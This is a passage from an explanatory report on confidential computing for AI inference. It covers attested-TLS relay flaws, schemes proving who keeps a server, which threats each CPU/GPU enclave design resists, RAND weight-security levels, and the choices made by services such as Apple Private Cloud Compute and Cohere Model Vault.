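The two sides partly have different customers in mind. A hospital that rents from a large cloud company can accept the exclusion of physical attacks if it mainly fears intruders and careless administrators, but not if it wants protection from the company's owners or from a government with power over them. Current hardware cannot provide that protection. Blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server are in the worst position because the server's operator may well be the attacker.

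### Attested TLS and connections to the wrong machine

Even a genuine attestation report can mislead the hospital if it describes a different machine from the one receiving the records. Websites protect connections with TLS (Transport Layer Security), in which a certificate proves the server's identity and a key exchange sets up the encryption. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so the client can check that the encrypted connection ends inside an enclave.

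Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two versions: Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Both send the report in place of the usual certificate, so the hospital learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls part of the network could divert the connection to any enclave in the world running the same software. Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion within a data centre from diversion to another one.

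Diverting a client to a secure enclave might do little harm, although it could send patient records to a country where the hospital is not allowed to send them. Diversion to a broken enclave is more dangerous, because one such enclave puts every client of that software at risk. After TEE.fail, an attacker could run that enclave on a machine at home.

The second problem is a relay, in which an attacker sits between the hospital and a genuine enclave, with a separate encrypted connection to each. *Intra-handshake.fail* (2026), by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, examined protocols that send the report while the connection is being set up. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none prevented a relay.

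*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) had already warned that a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own. The later work showed that the usual defence, putting the server's temporary public key in the attestation report, fails if an attacker obtains the matching private key.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in a product called Cocos AI, says the attacker must first extract the private key from the enclave through physical access, a side channel or a processor flaw. This requirement limits the attack. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the IETF by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), adds predictable keys to the list. It cites a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success.

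The draft gives the following picture for September 2026:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March and two more, both rated critical, in August |
| Prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after connection set-up in September |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July, but still vulnerable in the researchers' analysis |
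| Meta's AI | Still vulnerable in the researchers' analysis |

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. The Cocos AI flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both TDX and SEV-SNP, and had no patch when the record appeared in March. *TLS and TEEs*, from the makers of Cocos AI, acknowledges the finding. One of the August advisories covered a simpler mistake, where the software could accept an AMD report even if the field meant to tie it to the connection was empty.

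The draft compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The main flaw in attested TLS scores 7.5 out of 10, against 2.5 for TDXdown. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores. Vendors chose to exclude physical attacks, so the missing scores don't indicate how much damage these attacks do.

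In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objects to headlines declaring the field's core mechanism broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building attested TLS, not the hardware or remote attestation in general. That argument is fair, and the available repairs support it.

The researchers recommend that the enclave send its report after the connection is established and include a value that depends on the connection's shared secret. In the earlier key-exchange example, both ends computed the secret 54. An attacker relaying messages would share a different secret with each end, perhaps 54 with the hospital and 31 with the enclave. The enclave's report would then contain a fingerprint of 31. The hospital would expect a fingerprint of 54 and close the connection before sending any records.

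*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a repair that leaves the server's TLS messages unchanged. The client starts the connection normally but holds back its data until it has verified a report on where the server's part of the key exchange came from. Sardar and colleagues insist that a report must depend on a shared secret to prevent relays, so it would be sensible to put this design through the same formal analysis.

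Neither repair helps if an attestation key is stolen, because whoever holds it can sign a report containing whatever value the hospital expects. To rule out diversion, the hospital should also check an ordinary certificate that identifies the service.

### Proving who keeps the machine

Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". Several proposals would add that information to attestation. Most depend on an identifier unique to each processor, which appears in the attestation report or in the chip maker's certificates.

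In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it keeps. The hospital first runs the normal attestation checks and then looks for a certificate that matches the processor. An attacker who has extracted a key from their own machine can forge reports, but Intel's certificate ties that key to that machine's identifier, for which no reputable organisation has signed a certificate. The organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

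Rezabek and colleagues instead use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip on the server's motherboard that records which software started. The cloud company certifies either this chip or a software TPM that it provides to each virtual machine. The hospital checks that the TDX and TPM reports it receives describe the same machine. If the customer installs the host software, the TDX report also contains a fingerprint of the software TPM's signing key, and the physical chip releases that key only if approved software has started. If the cloud company runs the host, the check depends more on the company's honesty.

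Sakurai compares these two with three other schemes:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP only, and intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Proof of Cloud (Rezabek and colleagues) | The cloud company, through a TPM | Prototype for TDX only, and adds the TPM to what the hospital must trust |
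| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration can involve witnesses visiting the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The hospital must trust that organisation's physical security |

Sakurai presents speed as an advantage of TEE Anchor, which adds about 5 milliseconds to a check, while a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. A hospital that checks once per session would hardly notice either delay. The number of processors each method covers and the number of parties it requires the hospital to trust are better reasons to choose between them.

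TEE Anchor should also limit diversion, because a connection could reach only machines held by approved parties. Sakurai claims it would stop relays too, assuming that an attacker needs physical access to obtain an enclave's private key. NVD's record lists side channels and processor flaws as other ways to obtain the key, so a service still needs to fix its protocol.

The schemes certify processors, not GPUs, but they would also have blocked the attack that used the borrowed GPU report. That attack needed a forged CPU report, which the hospital would have rejected because nobody had certified the processor behind it.

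All these schemes prove that a particular company keeps the machine, but the hospital must still trust that company not to open it. If the company is the adversary, its certificate doesn't protect the hospital, even though it is accurate. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, made a related point in a comment quoted in the IETF draft: "CC alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty."

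### What leaving the GPU out would change

Of the failures above, only the borrowed report involves the GPU:

| Failure | Designs harmed | Would leaving the GPU out have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets read from CPU memory | All three | No |
| Forged CPU attestation | All three | No |
| GPU report borrowed from another machine | Trusted-GPU | Yes, but the forged CPU report would still be enough to steal the records |
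| Attested TLS diverted or relayed | Any that uses a vulnerable protocol | No |

The untrusted-GPU design is no safer than the others once an attacker controls or imitates the enclave. The enclave holds both the masks and the unmasked records, so masking then protects nothing.

Choosing an SGX process for its smaller TCB would not have helped either, because WireTap and TEE.fail both obtained SGX attestation keys. TDX attestation also depends on SGX, since two of Intel's own SGX enclaves help sign each TDX report. Chuang and colleagues describe one of these enclaves as the single source of trust for both technologies, so an attacker with one stolen key could forge reports for either.

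A trusted GPU may even reduce what someone tapping the CPU's memory can observe. In the CPU-only design, the model's intermediate results cross the memory bus whenever they outgrow the processor's caches. With a trusted GPU, they stay mostly in the GPU's HBM, which is much harder to probe. Nobody appears to have measured the benefit, and the record still passes through the VM's memory on its way to the GPU.

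Leaving the CPU out of the trusted base would have helped more. If the accelerator were the only TEE, as in one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's arrangements, a tap on the CPU's memory would yield only the hospital's ciphertext. A forged CPU attestation report would be useless because the hospital would encrypt its records for a key held in the accelerator. CC mode on Hopper and Blackwell does not support this arrangement because it requires a confidential VM on the CPU.

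## Which adversaries each design withstands, and what AI services have chosen

The right design depends on who the hospital is worried about. The table shows whether each design would keep a patient's records secret from each of six adversaries. It assumes current firmware, a fresh mask for every input in the untrusted-GPU design, and a GPU that serves only one confidential VM in the trusted-GPU design.

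| Adversary | CPU-only | Untrusted-GPU | Trusted-GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant of the same cloud | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Cloud administrator who controls the host software | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Insider with access to the board | No | No | No |
| Laboratory able to open chips | No | No | No |
| Compromised or compelled chip vendor | No | Only if it made the GPU and not the CPU | No, whichever chip it made |
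| Dishonest model owner | Only if the hospital can check the program | Only if the hospital can check the program | Only if the hospital can check the program |

The three columns are nearly the same because every design decrypts the record in a CPU enclave. The designs differ much more in how well they hide the model's weights and guarantee its results.

### Keeping the records secret

Another tenant who rents a virtual machine on the same server cannot access the enclave's memory, because the processor blocks it. Most published attacks on enclaves also need control of the host, and this tenant has no special rights there. Some timing leaks remain because the tenant and the enclave share parts of the processor. Adding a GPU changes little, since the tenant would find only masked numbers on an untrusted GPU and has no access to a trusted one. These ratings do not cover customers who share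 the hospital's model service, because only the serving software separates them.

A cloud administrator can't read the enclave's memory but can still attack the tokenizer, as TDXRay did, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU in all three designs. *OTRO*'s fix leaves the prompt's length visible, so the paper also suggests grouping requests by length. If a service padded every prompt to 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 bytes, the host would learn only which of the three sizes a prompt was padded to.

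An insider with access to the board can compromise all three designs, either by tapping the CPU's memory or by forging its attestation with a stolen key.

A laboratory that can open chips could probe inside the package. *OTRO* follows the usual practice of trusting HBM because it sits in the GPU package, which assumes that nobody will open the package. Opening an untrusted GPU would reveal only masked values, but the laboratory could open the CPU instead. The "no" in this row means that chip makers guarantee no defence, not that someone has demonstrated the theft.

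A chip vendor might become a threat without intending to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder could alter the vendor's source code or replace hardware before it reaches the data centre. A government could also order the vendor to cooperate. A compromised or coerced CPU maker could sign reports for a fake enclave, which would defeat every design. The untrusted-GPU design withstands a hostile GPU maker because the GPU never receives an unmasked record. The trusted-GPU design normally depends on two vendors, either of which could betray the hospital.

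The dishonest model owner is the one adversary whose software runs inside the enclave. Attestation doesn't show that this software is harmless, so the hospital has to check the source code and the binary. If the binary can't be rebuilt exactly from the source code, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest comparing the two with analysis tools or running a program that an independent party has built and checked. A retired program with a known flaw can still produce a genuine attestation report, so the hospital must remove that program's fingerprint from its list of accepted fingerprints.

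### Keeping the weights secret

The untrusted-GPU design does worst here. In Slalom, a cloud administrator can copy the weights from the GPU's memory, and most later schemes to hide the weights have failed.

The other two designs protect weights somewhat better than they protect records. The tokenizer leak reveals the prompt but not the model, so a cloud administrator should mostly fail to obtain the weights if the firmware is current. Physical attacks do more damage, however, because an attacker could obtain the whole model with a single forged attestation report.

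A model owner's adversary may be a customer, who can train a copy of the model on its answers by asking enough questions. No TEE prevents this, because the customer is using the service as intended. The research organisation RAND (2024) makes the same point about the most protective hardware it proposes for storing weights.

### Getting the right result

Allen and colleagues observe that others fairly often suspect organisations of running a different program from the one they claim to run. A company might advertise a large model and answer with a cheaper one. Attestation can expose the substitution only if it covers the weights. The loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend works with many models, so its fingerprint is the same for all of them. To know which model answered, the hospital would also need the loader to report a fingerprint of the weights.

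The untrusted-GPU design can protect correctness best. With Freivalds' test, the enclave catches a wrong multiplication whether a fault, an intruder or the GPU's maker caused it. A trusted GPU has no such check. If it miscalculates, its attestation report remains valid and the hospital receives the wrong answer. The CPU-only design has the same weakness but relies on one fewer chip. Untrusted-GPU designs that omit the test, such as *SpliTEE*, lose this advantage.

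Some attacks also destroy secrecy without affecting correctness. Someone who only records memory traffic learns about the data but doesn't change the answer. But a stolen attestation key would let an attacker run any model and forge its attestation. Even perfect attestation proves only that a particular model produced the answer, which may still be medically wrong.

### A clinic with a small model

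A clinic might use an open model of seven billion parameters to summarise 60 records a day, at 200 tokens per summary. At five tokens a second, a speed the ETH Zurich team exceeded in both SGX and TDX, writing all 60 would take 40 minutes. If the clinic rented an H100 instead, it would leave it idle for almost the entire day.

Chrapek and colleagues recommend CPU enclaves for this kind of work, for both cost and security reasons. The cost argument is sound for low volumes. The security argument rests partly on the H100's HBM being unencrypted, and TEE.fail has weakened it, because a server's encrypted memory modules turned out to be easier to attack than HBM. The better security reason for choosing the CPU is that the clinic has to trust fewer parts.

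The choice between SGX and TDX depends on the clinic's staff. SGX puts less software in the TCB, but Chrapek and colleagues had trouble with requests that Gramine did not fully support. With TDX, they had to do more of the security work themselves. For example, Gramine protects stored files automatically, whereas a TDX user has to set up disk encryption. A clinic without a security specialist could easily forget to do so and leave summaries readable on the cloud company's disks.

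The untrusted-GPU design would also work here, since the model is public and the enclave could prepare masks overnight, but it adds complexity to gain speed the clinic does not need.

The clinic may not need a cloud. A model this small runs on a single machine, which the clinic could keep in a locked room where no other company's staff could open it. The clinic would then have to maintain the machine and keep intruders out of its network. If it can't do that well, a rented enclave makes more sense.

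### A frontier model in another company's data centre

A developer who wants to place the weights of one of the most capable models in another company's data centre can rule out two of the three designs, leaving the trusted GPU. The CPU-only design is too slow to serve such a model to many users, and the untrusted-GPU design exposes the weights.

RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL4 is meant to withstand leading state-backed hacking groups. SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. NVIDIA's CC mode is now in commercial use, but it still falls short of the requirements:

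| RAND's requirement | What a trusted GPU offers |
|---|---|
| SL4: the TEE resists physical attacks | Chip makers exclude the serious ones |
| SL4: the weights' key originates in the TEE and stays there | Possible, if the developer builds a key service inside the enclave |
| SL4: the TEE runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but answers | The developer can audit its own program but not NVIDIA's firmware |
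| SL4: a separate room, constant guarding and limited output | The developer must arrange these with the data centre |
| SL5, for models that serve users: hardware that cannot output the weights, in a tamperproof enclosure | No equivalent |

The easiest place to keep the key is the cloud company's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could then change the access rules and decrypt the weights. They conclude that SL4 effectively requires a key service inside the enclave. Some confidential VMs have no suitable permanent storage, so the enclave has to run continuously and hold the key in its encrypted memory, which an insider with an interposer can tap.

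RAND also wants hardware to limit how much data can leave the protected area, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year, so that a thief would need years to extract the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, the whole protected area could send out about 400 tokens a second. The server with eight B200s described earlier produced 5,717 tokens a second, about 14 times the limit.

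In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area. If nine tokens in ten were reasoning, that server would still send out 572 tokens a second. RAND offers the 5% only as an example, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work at all. A limit this strict would be better suited to a model that helps a developer's own researchers than to one that serves the public.

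SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A developer can't count a confidential VM and a trusted GPU as two of these layers, because a stolen CPU attestation key defeats both.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They want the accelerator to protect its own memory even if the host is compromised, and note that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE in the CPU for this. They also want accelerators to resist tampering wherever they hold plaintext, including in the compute circuits.

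The draft also describes how a compromised host might leak the weights by running permitted operations in a particular order, even though each operation is harmless by itself. Signing each program does not prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the TCB and makes the accelerator check the sequence of operations. Such features take years to build into a chip, so the researchers urge developers to approach vendors while the chips are still being designed.

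The chip vendor remains a possible adversary despite these protections, because a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass all of them. For SL5, RAND recommends that developers make the hardware themselves or buy it from suppliers vetted by highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies. The draft adds physical inspection and tests on a sample of accelerators before developers accept a delivery.

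A trusted GPU is therefore the best of the three designs for this developer, but it does not reach SL4 or SL5. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4's isolation requirements but thought a more specialised one might. To meet them, the developer would in practice have to take over a locked room in the data centre, with guards who do not answer only to the building's owner. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal gives the developer control of the server, but someone else still owns the building.

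Many developers have not reached this level in their own facilities either. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers had roughly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### What deployed services chose

Five services show how companies have settled these questions in practice. All of them put the accelerator inside the trusted boundary:

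| Service | Main hardware | Is the accelerator the operator's own chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, in Apple's data centres | Apple silicon | Yes |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Google Cloud | Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | No |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs | Yes |
| Meta Private Processing | CPU and GPU TEEs | No |
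| Azure's confidential GPU machines | AMD CPUs, NVIDIA H100s | No |
| Cohere's Model Vault, encrypted tier | Intel or AMD CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs | No |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple launched it in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that new workloads would run on Google Cloud, the service's first use of another company's data centres. CIO Dive lists the Intel, NVIDIA and Google components, and NVIDIA specifies Blackwell GPUs in confidential computing (CC) mode.

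MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that its core requirements "remain exactly the same". Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists them, and in plain terms they are:

- The service uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the promises, so that users need not rely on policy.
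- Staff have no privileged way into a running server.
- An attacker cannot single out one user's requests.
- Outside researchers can verify the software.

The requirements may be the same, but users must now trust more companies. In the original service, they trusted Apple for the chip, the server, the software and the building. According to techyes (2026), a repost of a press article, Apple also scanned and checked each server before installing it. On Google Cloud, users rely on Intel's and NVIDIA's chips and on Google to keep people away from them. Apple can refuse to send data to a server that fails its checks, but it does not employ the people who can physically open the servers.

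Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators that Google designs itself. Users don't have to trust NVIDIA, but they have to trust Google more, because it owns the model, runs the cloud and designs the accelerator. The "cloud administrator", "chip vendor" and "model owner" rows of the table all describe employees of one company. Outside inspection matters more here, because a report from Google's hardware about Google's software is weak evidence that Google itself is behaving properly.

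Meta's Private Processing handles tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. *OTRO* says the system aims to hide users' data from both the cloud provider and Meta. Users still depend on Meta's software. In September 2026, researchers judged that Meta's AI still had attested connections vulnerable to relay attacks.

Microsoft's Azure rents out machines on which customers can run models themselves. The machine Chrapek and colleagues used pairs an H100 with 40 virtual cores of an AMD processor. A hospital that ran an open model there would have no separate model owner to worry about, but it would have to trust AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft's physical security, and configure the guest operating system correctly itself.

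Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, added confidential computing to Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that each customer gets a dedicated copy of the service in a confidential VM with GPUs in CC mode. When a machine starts, Intel's Trust Authority checks its hardware and software against approved values. On machines with Intel CPUs, the company that makes the processor therefore also checks its attestation report.

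A Cohere director told Kerner that nobody, "including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator", can see customers' data. Customers could not fully check this at launch because Cohere had not yet published the software that serves the model, though it planned to. A dishonest model owner could hide code in that software that copies their data. The director also said that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs a new check for each request or only when the machine starts.

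### Guards, published code and audits

Operators can fairly reply that, besides using TEEs, they guard their buildings, publish code and hire auditors. Each measure helps against a different adversary. Guards make it harder for an insider to reach a board unnoticed. Published code lets outsiders look for functions that a dishonest model owner might have hidden. Audits test whether staff follow the operator's announced rules.

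Apple's rule against singling out users also helps. Suppose a service spreads requests at random over 1,000 servers, and an insider has tapped one of them. If a patient sends 20 requests, there is about a 2% chance that at least one reaches the tapped server. The insider would see some patients' records but could not choose whose. But the rule does not protect the model's weights, because a single server may hold a complete copy.

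Audits also have limits. Apple (2026) published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on the controls over the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute's servers. The audit covered May 2025 to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find it hard to verify how far an operator restricts its own staff. Amazon had the security firm NCC Group examine its claims about such restrictions for its Nitro servers. This gives customers better evidence than Amazon's word, but they must still trust the examiner.

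The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the hardware cannot protect records from the company that controls the building. The hospital still has to trust the provider, though guards and audits give it better reasons to do so. If a government ordered the provider to tap a server, the guards would let the technicians in and the published code would not change.
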